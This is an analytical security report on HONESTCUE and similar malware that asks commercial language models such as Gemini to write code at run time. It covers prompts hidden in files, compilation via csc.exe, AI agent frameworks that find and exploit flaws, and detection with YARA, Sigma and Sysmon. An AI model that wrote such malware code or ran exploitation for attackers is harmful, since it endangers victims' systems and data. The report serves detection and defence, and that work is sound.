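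The Cork result about behaviour probably does apply to HONESTCUE, because the second stage must download and start a program for the attack to work, no matter how Gemini writes the code.

### Untested code and the need for a provider

Unreliable output may be a smaller problem than it appears. In the Madrid and Naples study, 79 of the 100 programs written from the task description alone needed no retries, and the number fell to 63 when the instructions asked for variation. The failures were mostly in the harder parts, especially encryption. The part that sent files, which is short networking code like HONESTCUE's second stage, took 101 attempts to produce 100 working versions. A capable model would probably write a simple downloader correctly nearly every time.

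When the code does fail, though, HONESTCUE is less able to recover than the researchers' system, which tested each part, returned the error to the model and requested a correction. GTIG describes no such loop in HONESTCUE. If a reply doesn't compile, the developer may lose that victim without learning why.

The dependence on a provider is harder to avoid. In theory, malware could carry its own small model. Hortea and colleagues tested seven small models on the file-finding part alone. The five smallest produced no working code. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), succeeded in 126 of 2,480 attempts, or about 5%, and would add a great deal to the size of a downloader. Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The study did not test mid-sized models like the one PROMPTLOCK uses, which are more capable but need a suitable machine.

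### AI features that do nothing useful

Some malware developers accept these costs and gain nothing. In a separate analysis, Unit 42 examined three very similar samples of an information stealer written in C#. The malware collected browser cookies, file lists and details of the computer, and it called OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo from four places in its code. None of the four calls helped it:

- One obtained the name of an evasion technique. The malware wrote the name in a log and never used the technique.
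- Another obtained the name of a method for disguising data, with the same result.
- A third chose a pause of between one and five seconds. If the model did not answer, the malware waited two seconds anyway.
- The last produced a harmless-sounding message to send with the stolen data, next to a label announcing that an LLM had enhanced the traffic.

Unit 42 called this "AI theater" and noted that the calls made the malware easier to detect. The samples sent their stolen data to an address on the same computer, so they may have been tests. Their log nevertheless listed the AI integration as fully operational, which is a good reason not to rely on a developer's own description of what the AI does.

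HONESTCUE's call to Gemini is different because the attack cannot continue without the reply. But the developer created that need by removing a few lines of code that could have stayed in the program. The call may therefore give the attacker very little, even though the malware depends on it.

The same analysis includes a more sensible use of a model. A dropper sent GPT-4 a description of the infected computer and installed its payload only if the model's response indicated that it was safe to do so. Malware normally makes this check against a built-in list of security products and other warning signs, and an analyst can read that list. Unit 42 wrote that when the decision is left to a model, defenders may be unable to tell what the attackers are trying to avoid. This is a real gain for the attacker, but it depends on requesting an assessment of each computer, which HONESTCUE never does.

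### A new phase or a set of prototypes?

GTIG claimed in its November 2025 report that malware calling AI models marked a "new operational phase of AI abuse". The case against this description is that most of the examples were either unfinished or did not need the AI. Even for PROMPTSTEAL, the clearest exception, GTIG did not show that model-written commands worked better than ordinary commands would have.

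GTIG's chief analyst, John Hultquist, accepted part of this criticism. "While most of this is experimental, it's a step forward from hypothetical," he told Assured Intelligence (2025), adding that the technique would soon be practical. In February 2026, GTIG likewise described its findings as "early indicators and offensive proofs of concept".

Hultquist's reply is a good defence of publishing the findings, because defenders benefit from learning about a technique before it works well. It is a weaker defence of the word "operational", which fits PROMPTSTEAL but not most of the other examples. Readers can also check his prediction against the reports GTIG published over the following year.

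| GTIG report | Overall judgement | Prominent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | A "new operational phase" | Malware that calls a model while it runs |
| February 2026 | "Early indicators" and proofs of concept | Attackers using AI for research, phishing and coding, with HONESTCUE as an experiment |
| May 2026 | A move from "nascent" to "industrial-scale" use | AI in many parts of attackers' work, including finding software flaws |
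| September 2026 | A move "from prompting to autonomy" | Systems of AI agents that attackers build and direct |
| November 2026 | Agent activity "crosses a significant threshold" | Agents that find and exploit flaws without a person |

The judgements become steadily more serious after February, but they are about different things. In GTIG's May report, "industrial-scale" refers to attackers' use of generative models throughout their workflow, not to malware that requests code while it runs. The later reports are mainly about agents. Together, the reports show that attackers are using AI more, but not that HONESTCUE's technique has become popular.

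### How far has the technique spread?

No source gives the number of computers infected by malware that gets program code from a model. None of the three named families that do this, HONESTCUE, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTLOCK, has a publicly known victim. Of the families GTIG named, the two that use AI at run time and have known victims are PROMPTSTEAL, which requests commands, and QUIETVAULT, which requests a file search.

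The lack of known victims is only moderate evidence that there are none. A victim could easily miss HONESTCUE, and an investigator might find the final payload without learning what downloaded it. But security companies have been looking for this kind of malware since at least mid-2025, and a successful campaign would leave many copies of the original file for them to find.

The best-known figure on spread comes from Unit 42, which counted 405 AI-related samples, 12 of which reached its customers. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, presents this as evidence that AI does not make malware more successful. The figure isn't enough to show that, because a rate of about 3% could be low, normal or high, depending on what share of ordinary malware samples reach the same customers. The customer data is also too old to cover HONESTCUE.

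### Agents on the attacker's own computers

By late 2026, attackers were using AI in real break-ins, but mostly without putting the model calls inside malware. An attacker can instead run an AI agent on a server and direct it at victims from there. An agent uses a model to plan a task, carry out steps with other software, and adjust to the results. CyberInsider reports a case from GTIG's September findings in which a financially motivated attacker used several agents to build and launch a large credential theft operation in less than six hours.

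The November report has more examples. GTIG saw attackers using several free, publicly available agent frameworks originally built for security testing (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had used one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. HONESTCUE has no comparable record of use.

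GTIG's main example is a system called exploit_agent, which it found on an attacker's exposed server. The system compares popular web software before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, then writes and runs an exploit for it. The server also held stolen data. Comments in the files were in Russian, and the data suggested that the targets were French websites, but GTIG did not name a group or country behind the system.

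*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes this as an attack with no person involved at any stage, but the GTIG sentence it quotes covers only finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Someone also had to build the system, supply its API keys and start it. Even on the narrower reading, exploit_agent did far more with a model than HONESTCUE does.

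Like HONESTCUE, exploit_agent obtains new code from a model during an attack, but the request comes from the attacker's server, not the victim's computer. This removes several of HONESTCUE's weaknesses:

| | HONESTCUE | exploit_agent |
|---|---|---|
| Computer that contacts the model | The victim's | The attacker's |
| What the victim's network can record | A connection to Gemini | The attack itself, but no connection to a model |
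| Where the API key is | Presumably in or with the malware | On the attacker's server |
| If the code fails | The infection may stop | The attacker can try again |
| If a provider closes the account | The malware gets no second stage | The attacker may switch to another model, including a local one |

Failed attempts matter less to attackers, which helps explain why unreliable code has not stopped this approach. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and were probably written by AI. An attacker with an automated system can discard a hundred bad exploits and use the one that works.

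The agent frameworks are also built for a different purpose from HONESTCUE. GTIG says they "trade stealth for velocity", because they leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. HONESTCUE's developers gave up speed and reliability in the hope of making it harder to detect. So far, there is much more evidence of attackers choosing speed over stealth.

Some developers are still putting model calls inside malware. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that Cisco Talos found and linked to someone who had posted on criminal forums. It queries up to four models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google, and takes the action that gets the most votes. This could make it less dependent on any one provider than HONESTCUE is. Talos has not confirmed its use in a real attack, and the publicly distributed version had placeholders instead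 of working API keys.

CLOSEDQUORUM does not request program code either. The models choose from a fixed menu of actions, such as stealing data or keeping the malware running (Markovic, 2026, *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*). The code for those actions is already in the file.

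## Can HONESTCUE-like malware be found before it runs?

HONESTCUE-like malware can often be found before it runs, because a program that calls a model has to contain the means to do so. HONESTCUE's original file lacks the second-stage code, but it contains a prompt. It also needs Gemini's web address, an API key or some way to get one, and code that handles the reply. An analyst can look for all of these without running the program, but ordinary AI software contains them too. Such searches have found previously unknown malware, but nobody has shown that they are accurate enough to block programs automatically.

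A hard-coded prompt can be more reliable to search for than the code it produces, because the prompt is the same in every copy of a version. GTIG has published three of HONESTCUE's prompts, so defenders can search files for the exact wording. This would rarely flag harmless software, although it would match saved copies of GTIG's report. It would miss any version with a different prompt, so finding new malware takes a more general search.

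### The SentinelLABS hunt

SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, carried out a search like this on VirusTotal in 2025. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, in *LABScon25 Replay*, explain that much of the malware that uses LLMs has the same weakness, because its developers write API keys and prompts directly into it. The hunt had four steps:

1. The team wrote a YARA rule for the formats of model providers' API keys. OpenAI's keys, for example, contain a fixed identifier in Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary letters and digits.
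2. It used the rule in a year-long search of files on VirusTotal.
3. It searched programs for text with the structure of a prompt.
4. It used small LLM classifiers to rate those prompts for malicious intent.

The key search found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 distinct keys. *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* (Paganini, 2025) reports that most were accidental leaks from harmless software. *LLM Malware In the Wild* (Delamotte, 2025), a summary written for a conference, instead emphasises the "fully-weaponised binaries and scripts" that the rule matched. Both descriptions can be true, but neither source gives the number of malicious files, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the matches were malware.

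Cyber Security News' *LLM-enabled MalTerminal Malware GPT-4* reports that the team narrowed down 7,000 files by focusing on those with several API keys, which malware might carry in case one stops working, and on prompts with malicious intent. These clues led to a Windows program called MalTerminal.exe and related Python scripts.

MalTerminal lets its operator choose between ransomware and a reverse shell, then has OpenAI's GPT-4 write the code. Like HONESTCUE, it gets code from a commercial model while it runs. But a request for ransomware is hard to word innocently, so a search based on intent had a good chance of finding MalTerminal.

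SentinelLABS thinks MalTerminal is probably the earliest known malware of this kind. Its reason is that the program contains an API address that OpenAI deprecated in early November 2023 (The Hacker News, 2025). This is good evidence of age but not proof, because a deprecated address can keep working for a while and old example code stays online for years.

The team found no evidence that anyone had used MalTerminal in an attack. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware*, published in December 2025, added that traces in the program strongly suggested a security researcher or company had made it. Some of the scripts found with MalTerminal fit that explanation, because they form FalconShield, a defensive tool that uses GPT to check whether a Python file is malicious.

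The hunt's best-known discovery was therefore probably not an attacker's tool. The prompt search also found an assistant for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, and an agent for testing defences. A search for malicious intent can find software built for attacks, but it cannot show who built the software or whether they had permission.

### API keys in harmless apps

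The key search might have missed HONESTCUE. Delamotte describes a rule for OpenAI and Anthropic keys and does not mention Gemini. Fishbein's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes a later search of VirusTotal, using a rule that covered keys for Gemini, OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and several other providers. The search found 647 distinct keys in 659 files, and about 62% of the keys were for Gemini.

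Most of the files were Android apps whose developers had included a key for a feature such as translation or a chatbot. Fishbein singled out only a few malicious files, including three copies of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, and a backdoor called SolarMarker. Nothing in her account suggests that any of them called a model. She thought another Windows program, which contained keys for three providers, had more likely collected them from a developer's computer. A key in a malicious file may therefore be stolen data that the malware never uses.

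Her results also weaken the idea that several keys in one file suggest malware. A pirated Italian dictionary app contained 37 keys for three providers. Several keys may justify examining a file sooner, but not blocking it.

Fishbein's search found about a tenth as many keys as SentinelLABS's, even though it seems to have covered more providers. Neither account explains the difference. The totals probably depend heavily on the exact rule and the files searched, so they are a poor guide to how common this malware is.

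About 99.5% of the keys no longer worked when Fishbein tested them. Many of the files were old, and she also suspects that providers scan VirusTotal for their own keys and revoke them. A file search can still find a key that no longer works, because its text remains in the file.

### What a Gemini reference proves

A YARA rule can look for references to Gemini's API as well as for keys. MalwareBazaar, a website where researchers share malware samples, lists a public rule called LLM_API_Gemini, described as "References Google Gemini API (PROMPTFLUX / HONESTCUE-style)". As of 8 August 2026, the site showed one sighting and no matching samples.

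That sighting is not evidence of another HONESTCUE infection, or even of another HONESTCUE file. "HONESTCUE-style" describes the kind of program the rule's author wanted to find. The same author's rule for OpenAI references also had one sighting on MalwareBazaar, and the two first-seen times are identical to the second. One file may have triggered both rules. A harmless program that lets users choose between AI providers could do that.

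A match shows only that a file contains the rule's patterns. The program may never contact Gemini, because the reference to Gemini could be in unused code or in a security product's list of addresses to watch. If the program does contact Gemini, the match doesn't show what it does with the reply.

Even in malware, a reference to an LLM doesn't prove that the program runs code from one. Akamai investigated a malicious file that had matched several YARA rules, expecting another program that ran code from an LLM. Instead, the file used an address in the style of a model API to communicate with the attacker's own server. Rubrik Zero Labs' *The Evolving Threat Landscape* reports more than 1,000 malicious programs on VirusTotal that call LLM providers, but some of them use AI only to lure people into installing them.

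How suspicious a match is depends on where the file is. An unknown program that refers to Gemini deserves a closer look on an office computer with no approved AI software, but such references are routine on the computer of someone who builds AI apps.

### Reading the prompt with the code

HONESTCUE would be a harder test for SentinelLABS's method than MalTerminal was. A search could find HONESTCUE's prompts if they were stored as readable text, but a classifier that rated them for malicious intent might treat most of them as ordinary programming requests. It might rate the prompt that forbids writing to disk as more malicious. Nobody has published the results of such a test.

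Other malware also sends prompts that look harmless. The information stealer that used GPT-3.5-Turbo to choose how long to pause sent the model the computer's operating system, processor type and username. Unit 42 found that the prompt requested only a number. A classifier could easily label this prompt as a clumsy attempt to tune a program's performance.

An analyst with the file has an advantage over Google, however, because the file supplies some of the context that, as GTIG noted, the prompt lacks on its own. It shows that a finished program requests the code, and it may show what happens to the reply. Suppose an analyst compares HONESTCUE with a version of TideClock, the invented tide program, that summarises the day's tides, and with an AI coding tool:

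| Feature | TideClock | AI coding tool | HONESTCUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Requests program code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can run the code it receives | No | Often | Yes |
| Gives the user a way to request or review the code | Not needed | Usually | None reported |

A rule that looked only for a call to a model would flag all three programs. If the rule also required a reference to the C# compiler, it would no longer flag TideClock, but it might still flag the coding tool. To tell the remaining two apart, the analyst has to trace how the program uses the model's reply and check whether the user has any part in the process. The analyst can do this without running the file, but it takes more than searching for a few pieces of text.

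An LLM could do some of this reading, although it might make the opposite mistake and flag harmless code. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) found that models often mislabelled scripts that download safe programs as malware droppers, because they reacted to the network command instead of analysing the code. HONESTCUE's prompts describe the same kind of download, so a model could flag them because of the download alone, and it would then flag ordinary installers too.

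### When the clues are missing

A text search works only if the text is readable. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* reports that PROMPTSTEAL sent its prompts in Base64 to avoid detection. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* attributes the encoding to one variant, so other samples may not use it. Base64 is easy to reverse, and a YARA rule can search for the encoded form of a known phrase. Encryption is harder to get around because the readable prompt may appear only in memory after the program starts. GTIG has not said whether HONESTCUE's prompts were readable in the original files.

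The malware may also lack an embedded API key. Operators can supply one after installation, as GTIG reports for PROMPTSPY. Of the five malware families in Fishbein's comparison, only MalTerminal and PROMPTFLUX had a known hard-coded key, so a search for keys alone could miss the other three. QUIETVAULT uses the victim's AI tools, and PROMPTLOCK uses a model that needs no commercial key. For PROMPTSTEAL, Fishbein cites an analysis that reported no embedded key, while GTIG thinks the malware used stolen tokens.

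Prompts are harder for malware to do without than API keys. A program that uses a local model still needs some way to tell the model what to do, so searching for prompts might find PROMPTLOCK where searching for keys would not. SentinelOne expects malware to use local models more, which would reduce what providers can see but would not necessarily remove the prompts from the files.

Rubrik Zero Labs expects some attackers to call the model from their own server instead. The malware would then need neither a model's address nor an API key, and the prompt could stay on the server too. It would look to a file scanner like ordinary malware that receives instructions from its operator. But it would have to contact the attacker's server, so it would lose the cover HONESTCUE gets from connecting to Google.

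### How accurate are the detectors?

No public test from 2026 appears to measure both missed malware and false alarms for programs like HONESTCUE. The available figures come from broader collections or from a different kind of detection.

The largest collection comes from the security company Arctic Wolf, which analysed 22,331 files from malware repositories that had matched its YARA rules for signs of AI use between February 2025 and February 2026. About 8% appeared to call a model at run time, and about 7% contained a hard-coded API key. Most of the rest showed only signs that an LLM had helped write them, such as tutorial-style comments.

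Signature-based antivirus products had not detected 39% of the files when Arctic Wolf collected them. The company takes this as a sign of evasion or new kinds of code. That may be partly right, but some of the files could not run because they tried to load software components that do not exist, and missing a broken program does little harm. Arctic Wolf does not give a separate figure for files that call a model, so the 39% cannot be used as a miss rate for HONESTCUE-like malware.

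Arctic Wolf tested its own product in its lab on a smaller set of samples, and the product blocked most of them before they ran. It used machine learning to classify each file by its structure, without needing a signature for that particular malware. This suggests static detection can work on new AI-related malware, but the company did not give the exact share blocked or report how many harmless AI programs the product would block.

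All 12 of the AI-related samples that reached the computers of Unit 42's customers raised alerts, and none needed a new method of detection. This is only weak evidence that HONESTCUE would be detected, because Unit 42 does not describe any of the samples as calling a model for code. They included ransomware that an LLM had probably helped write and ordinary malware in AI-themed packaging.

*Trident* (2026) comes closer to a proper measurement, although it tested Gemini on sandbox reports of what programs did, not on the files themselves. Gemini identified 481 of 500 malicious samples (96.2%). It also flagged harmless programs among another 500, including one partly for changing the computer's internet proxy settings. A sandbox can produce such a report before a file reaches a victim, but it has to run the file to do so.

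A fair test of a detector for HONESTCUE-like malware would need to include harmless programs that also request code from a model and run it, since the detector is most likely to mistake those for malware. The test would also need more malware than researchers have publicly described, because a detector could recognise all of the handful of known families and still miss a new one.

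## What can defenders see when such malware runs?

HONESTCUE should leave traces in ordinary Windows logs at almost every step. The infected computer looks up Gemini's address, starts Microsoft's C# compiler, writes temporary files and contacts the server that hosts the final payload. Harmless software does all of these things too, so a single event rarely justifies an alarm. Defenders have much stronger evidence when they can link several events to the same program.

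Many of the relevant logs come from Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that logs activity on Windows computers under numbered event types. Event 1 records a program starting, event 3 a network connection, and event 11 a new file. Event 22 records a DNS query, in which a computer looks up the network address behind a name. GTIG has not published logs from an infected computer, so the table combines GTIG's description of the chain with Microsoft's documentation and published detection rules.

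| Step | Observable event | Where it is recorded | Harmless activity that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original program starts | A new process | Sysmon event 1 | Someone opening newly installed software |
| It requests code from Gemini | A DNS query and an encrypted connection | Sysmon events 22 and 3, network logs | Approved AI software, developers' scripts |
| The source code is compiled | The compiler starts and temporary files appear | Sysmon events 1 and 11 | PowerShell scripts, web servers, administration tools |
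| The second stage runs | .NET loads a program from memory | Antivirus records, if the scan finds something | Software that loads add-on modules |
| It downloads the final payload | A DNS query for Discord or another host | Sysmon events 22 and 3, network logs | People sharing files on Discord |
| It starts the final payload | A new file and process, or another load from memory | Sysmon events 1 and 11, or antivirus records | Installers and update programs |

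### The compiler and its temporary files

Compiling the source code is the most distinctive step. MITRE ATT&CK lists this technique as Compile After Delivery (T1027.004). Its *Detection Strategy for Compile After Delivery* (2025) recommends looking for a compiler that starts outside a normal programming environment, followed by a newly written program that runs or connects to the network.

CSharpCodeProvider does not start the compiler as soon as a program loads it. The component can also generate C# text, which needs no compiler. When a program asks it to compile source code held in memory, Microsoft's *CSharpCodeProvider.cs*, the component's published source code, shows the following steps:

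1. It writes the source code to a temporary file ending in .cs.
2. It creates an empty file for the compiled program.
3. It writes the compiler's settings to a temporary file ending in .cmdline.
4. It starts the compiler, csc.exe, and waits for it to finish.
5. If the caller chose the in-memory option, it reads the compiled program from disk and loads it into memory.

Even with the in-memory option, the compiler therefore writes the compiled program to disk. The option affects only how the program is loaded and whether its file stays there afterwards. According to Microsoft's *TempFileCollection Constructors*, a separate setting determines whether Windows keeps or deletes the other temporary files after compilation.

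If HONESTCUE uses the component as GTIG describes, both the source code Gemini generates and the compiled second stage are briefly on the victim's disk. The method is "fileless" only in the sense that neither normally remains there. GTIG's statement that it leaves no payload artefacts on the disk applies only after the clean-up.

A scanner that checks new files therefore has a chance to examine the second stage before it runs. Security software that keeps copies of new files could also preserve the source code, giving investigators somewhere to look besides the computer's memory and Google's records. Sysmon event 11 is less useful here because it records a file's creation but not its contents.

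The compiler also starts before anything has checked whether Gemini's code is valid, so an infection that fails because of a mistake in that code would still produce the same process event as a successful one.

### Existing rules for the compiler

Sigma is a shared format for detection rules that defenders can convert for different security products. Several Sigma rules cover this technique. *Dynamic .NET Compilation Via Csc.EXE*, by Roth and X__Junior (a username), matches when csc.exe runs with a command line that includes a temporary folder or certain user folders. HONESTCUE would probably match this rule because the component passes the compiler the location of the .cmdline file, which is normally in the user's temporary folder.

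frack113 (2022), in *Dynamic CSharp Compile Artefact*, looks for the .cmdline file itself. The rule's description mentions processes that can compile C# "without touching disk", which is odd for a rule that depends on a file. Microsoft's source code supports the rule and not that part of the description.

A third rule, Bencherchali's *Dynamic .NET Compilation Via Csc.EXE*, searches for a short sequence of compiler options. That sequence is in Microsoft's source code, so the rule should match any program that compiles C# through this component. It has no folder restriction, which makes it better suited to searching old logs than to raising alerts.

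None of these rules shows why a program is compiling code. Stevens (2019) traced PowerShell's Add-Type command as it compiled a single harmless line of C#. The command started csc.exe, created several files in the user's temporary folder and then removed them. An administrator's script could therefore produce nearly the same events as HONESTCUE.

Roth and X__Junior's rule excludes some known sources of harmless compilation, including Microsoft's web server, programs in the Program Files folders, the software installer Chocolatey, and particular commands from Microsoft Defender and the administration tool Ansible. They still rate its severity as medium, and frack113 rates the file rule as low. Those ratings seem right for a single event that administrators can cause every day.

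MITRE's broader strategy relies on the newly written program running or connecting to the network, but .NET loads HONESTCUE's second stage into a process that is already running. The download would probably appear in the logs under that process's name. The version that saves the final payload to a temporary file fits the strategy better, because that file then starts as a new program. To cover both versions, defenders should also check what the program that started the compiler does next.

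### Code loaded from memory and files from Discord

Running code from memory hides less from antivirus software than it once did. Microsoft (2019) explained that antivirus products used to automatically scan .NET programs loaded from disk, but not those loaded from elsewhere. Its Defender documentation now lists .NET Framework 4.8 and later as supporting scans of all .NET programs.

On an up-to-date computer, antivirus software should therefore be able to scan HONESTCUE's second stage and any final payload that .NET loads from memory. The scan may be more useful for the payload, which could be known malware, than for the second stage, a short download program that may have no known signature. GTIG has not reported how antivirus products responded to either.

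The download produces another event. *Suspicious Process With Discord DNS Query*, by Contreras and Velazco, describes a rule for DNS queries about Discord from programs other than the Discord application. It cites the earlier WhisperGate campaign, in which attackers hosted malicious files on Discord. Splunk's *Windows Abused Web Services* covers the address of Discord's content delivery network, along with file-sharing and similar services.

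A Discord query from an unfamiliar program is suspicious on an accountant's computer, but less so on the computer of someone who writes Discord bots. Defenders also can't learn anything from the query about the file the program downloads. GTIG gave Discord as only one example of where the developer hosted payloads, so a rule for Discord would miss downloads from other hosts.

### Why the name of the program matters

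Blocking every Google address would be impractical for most organisations, because it would cut off email, search, maps and a lot of software that relies on Google's cloud. Blocking only the Gemini API is more realistic. If HONESTCUE uses the address that GTIG published for PROMPTSPY, this would stop the second stage from arriving. It would also stop every approved program that uses that address, so it suits only organisations with little or no need for the API.

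Trusting every Google address would let HONESTCUE's request through, because Google's good reputation doesn't show whether the program connecting to it is safe.

A network monitor can't supply that missing information, because encryption hides the API key, the prompt and the C# code in the reply. If HONESTCUE and TideClock, the invented tide program, ran on the same computer, their requests would look very similar to the monitor.

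An organisation can decrypt its own traffic by sending it through an inspection server that its computers trust. This could capture the whole second stage, which would be valuable after an attack, but it might not raise an alarm because the prompt looks ordinary. The server would also expose employees' confidential traffic to whoever runs it, and some programs won't connect through it.

Logs from the computer itself are more useful here because they can record which program made the request. A DNS query for Gemini may look identical on the network whether it comes from an approved coding tool or from an unknown program that arrived by email an hour earlier, but only the second is worth investigating.

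*Connection to Common Large Language Model Endpoints* (2025), a rule from the security company Elastic, combines the two kinds of information. It raises an alert when certain programs look up any of more than 120 AI service addresses, including the Gemini API's. These programs include scripting tools such as PowerShell and Python, as well as programs without a trusted digital signature that run from users' folders.

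GTIG has not published where HONESTCUE's files were stored or whether they were signed. An unsigned copy in a user's download folder would match Elastic's rule. The rule ignores the Program Files folders, common browsers and software signed by several well-known companies, so it would miss malware covered by any of those exclusions. Excluding Program Files is a reasonable compromise, since ordinary users usually can't install software there without an administrator's permission.

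Even with these exclusions, Elastic labels the October 2026 version of the rule "Noise: High". Developers often run Python scripts that call a model, and people try out new AI tools without telling the security team. An organisation would need to add its own exceptions before anyone could deal with the alerts promptly.

### Splunk's rules for PROMPTFLUX

The name of a malware family on a set of rules does not guarantee that each rule will detect it. Splunk's *PromptFlux* groups three detections:

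- a new item in the Startup folder
- a DNS query for an AI platform
- an executable or script created in a temporary folder

The first fits GTIG's account well, because PROMPTFLUX saves its new version in the Startup folder. The second, version 1 of Splunk's *Windows AI Platform DNS Query*, fits badly because it matches only one address, which belongs to Hugging Face, while PROMPTFLUX contacts Gemini. The rule also covers only five named programs, which don't include the one that normally runs VBScript files on Windows.

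As written, the DNS rule would therefore miss the Gemini API request that makes PROMPTFLUX unusual. The rule is a better fit for PROMPTSTEAL, which does use Hugging Face, but it would detect that malware only if it ran under one of the five names. Splunk ships the rule disabled. Once enabled, it runs hourly by default, which is acceptable for an investigation but too slow to stop a downloader.

HONESTCUE would not match the DNS rule either. GTIG has not reported that HONESTCUE uses the Startup folder, so the rule for temporary folders is the most likely of the three to detect it. The compiler writes a new program there, and one of the published prompts includes an instruction for Gemini to save the final payload there too. Whether the rule would match depends on which file types it covers.

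Splunk reports that the DNS rule passes its tests, but this shows only that the rule finds the events in Splunk's own test data. A defender who wants to cover HONESTCUE should read the addresses and program names in each rule before relying on its title. Defenders can test the rules safely by writing a harmless program that requests code for a greeting from Gemini, compiles it and displays the greeting, then checking which alerts appear.

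### Malware that imitated a model API

*What We Do In The Shadow (AI)* (Gilvarg, 2025) gives more detail about the malware that Akamai found using an address that looked like a model API's. The remote-control program first tried to contact an attacker's server directly. When that failed, it sent its messages to a server on Tencent's cloud, using the web path that OpenAI introduced for chat requests and that many other providers have copied.

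Gilvarg found that the messages did not look like chat requests. A normal request contains an authorisation header, a model name and a list of messages, but the malware sent a block of encoded text with none of these and expected an encoded instruction in return. Gilvarg concluded that the attackers probably chose the path as camouflage, but noted that an LLM could in theory have been behind the server.

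To check what normal traffic looks like, Akamai examined 151 such addresses that its customers used. No formal standard exists for them, but every conversation had a similar structure. Gilvarg therefore recommends flagging requests that lack the usual fields or go to unfamiliar servers.

The advice would work better against this malware than against HONESTCUE. An attacker who owns the server can use any message format, but HONESTCUE needs an answer from the real Gemini, so it has to send a valid request to Google's address. Checking the fields also requires readable traffic, which usually means decrypting it. Akamai started from a suspicious file, not from network traffic.

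The phrase "AI traffic" can mislead a defender. The malware Akamai described sent traffic that resembled a model request but went to an attacker, while HONESTCUE sends real requests to Gemini. A list of trusted AI addresses would help defenders spot the malware Akamai described, but could make HONESTCUE harder to notice.

### From 10,000 computers to four

Combining events can greatly reduce the number of alerts. In an invented example, an organisation has 10,000 computers, and 2,000 of them contact the Gemini API in a day. On 50 of those, the program contacting the API is not on the organisation's approved list. On 4 of the 50, the same program starts a C# compiler soon afterwards.

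Suppose also that 5 of the 10,000 computers are infected with malware like HONESTCUE, and that checking one computer takes 15 minutes.

| Computers checked | Number | Infected computers included | Share infected | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 5 | 0.05% | 2,500 hours |
| Those that contact Gemini | 2,000 | 5 | 0.25% | 500 hours |
| Those that do so from an unapproved program | 50 | 4 | 8% | 12.5 hours |
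| Those where that program also starts a compiler | 4 | 3 | 75% | 1 hour |

The approved list narrows the search the most, from 2,000 computers to 50, but it also excludes one infected computer. Perhaps the organisation had approved a whole scripting tool instead of one particular script, so anything that ran inside the tool counted as approved. A narrower entry would prevent this mistake but would need more frequent updates.

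The compiler condition reduces the work from 12.5 hours to one hour but misses another infected computer. Gemini may have refused the malware's request, leaving nothing to compile, or the computer may have failed to send its process logs. The original malware is still on that computer and could try again. The condition would also miss malware such as PROMPTSTEAL, which runs commands without compiling them.

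Even the first condition can miss infections. Every infected computer in the example contacts Gemini, but similar malware could use a different provider, and an infected computer that was offline that day would make no request.

The fourth computer on the final list is a false alarm. It might belong to a programmer who installed an AI coding tool without permission and used it to test C# code. On most days a real organisation would probably have no infected computers, so every alert would be false. The 75% in the table depends on an invented number of infections, so it does not predict how well the method would work in practice.

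MITRE lets each organisation set the time allowed between compilation and later activity. A short window may miss a slow reply from Gemini, while a day-long window would include many unrelated compilations. Requiring the same program to contact Gemini and start the compiler, rather than only requiring both events on the same computer, removes most coincidences.

The organisation could investigate the 4 computers immediately, review the 50 during the day and use the list of 2,000 to find out which programs call Gemini. A missed compiler event would then delay the discovery of an infection instead of preventing it.

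### Controls and their costs

The obvious first step is an inventory of approved AI use, because the example depends on one. Gilvarg also recommends that organisations know which AI addresses their software should be using. A useful inventory would record each program, its purpose, its provider and the people responsible. The main difficulty is keeping it current. If approval takes weeks, employees will install tools without approval, and most of the programs flagged as unapproved will be harmless.

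Application control allows only approved programs to run. It is the strongest of these measures because it could stop HONESTCUE at the first step, before the malware contacts Gemini. Microsoft's version for Windows, App Control, also has an option called Dynamic Code Security that checks code .NET loads while a program is running. Microsoft added this option because researchers had found that programs could get around the controls by using .NET to load or generate code.

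The drawback of application control is the effort needed to keep approved software working. Microsoft warns that App Control can slow down .NET programs in some circumstances, and one of its suggestions is to avoid frequent policy updates, which is difficult for an organisation whose employees regularly need new software. Application control is easiest to justify on computers that rarely change, such as payment terminals, and hardest to justify on programmers' computers.

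Removing the compiler is less promising. An older MITRE ATT&CK page, *Compile After Delivery Mitigation*, suggests removing unneeded compilers but warns that blocking all compilation can break legitimate software. The compiler that HONESTCUE uses is part of Windows. Victor and Fernandez similarly wrote of LokiBot that preventive controls could not easily stop the technique.

Network evidence is much clearer when approved programs send their model API requests through an internal server, which adds the organisation's API key and passes the requests to the provider. The organisation can then block direct connections to model APIs from all other computers. In the invented example, the 2,000 computers would no longer contact Gemini directly, so any attempt to do so would stand out.

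This should stop HONESTCUE as GTIG describes it, because nothing in that account suggests the malware can find and use an organisation's internal server. But software that connects only to its maker's AI service may need an exception, and a fault in the server could interrupt every AI tool at once. The server would also hold a large collection of prompts, some confidential.

A central server that holds an organisation's API keys would also be an attractive target, because an attacker who broke into it could steal all of the keys instead of one. GTIG reported that attackers regularly take API keys from One API and New API, two platforms through which people reach AI models, by exploiting weaknesses such as default passwords, poor authentication and missing rate limits.

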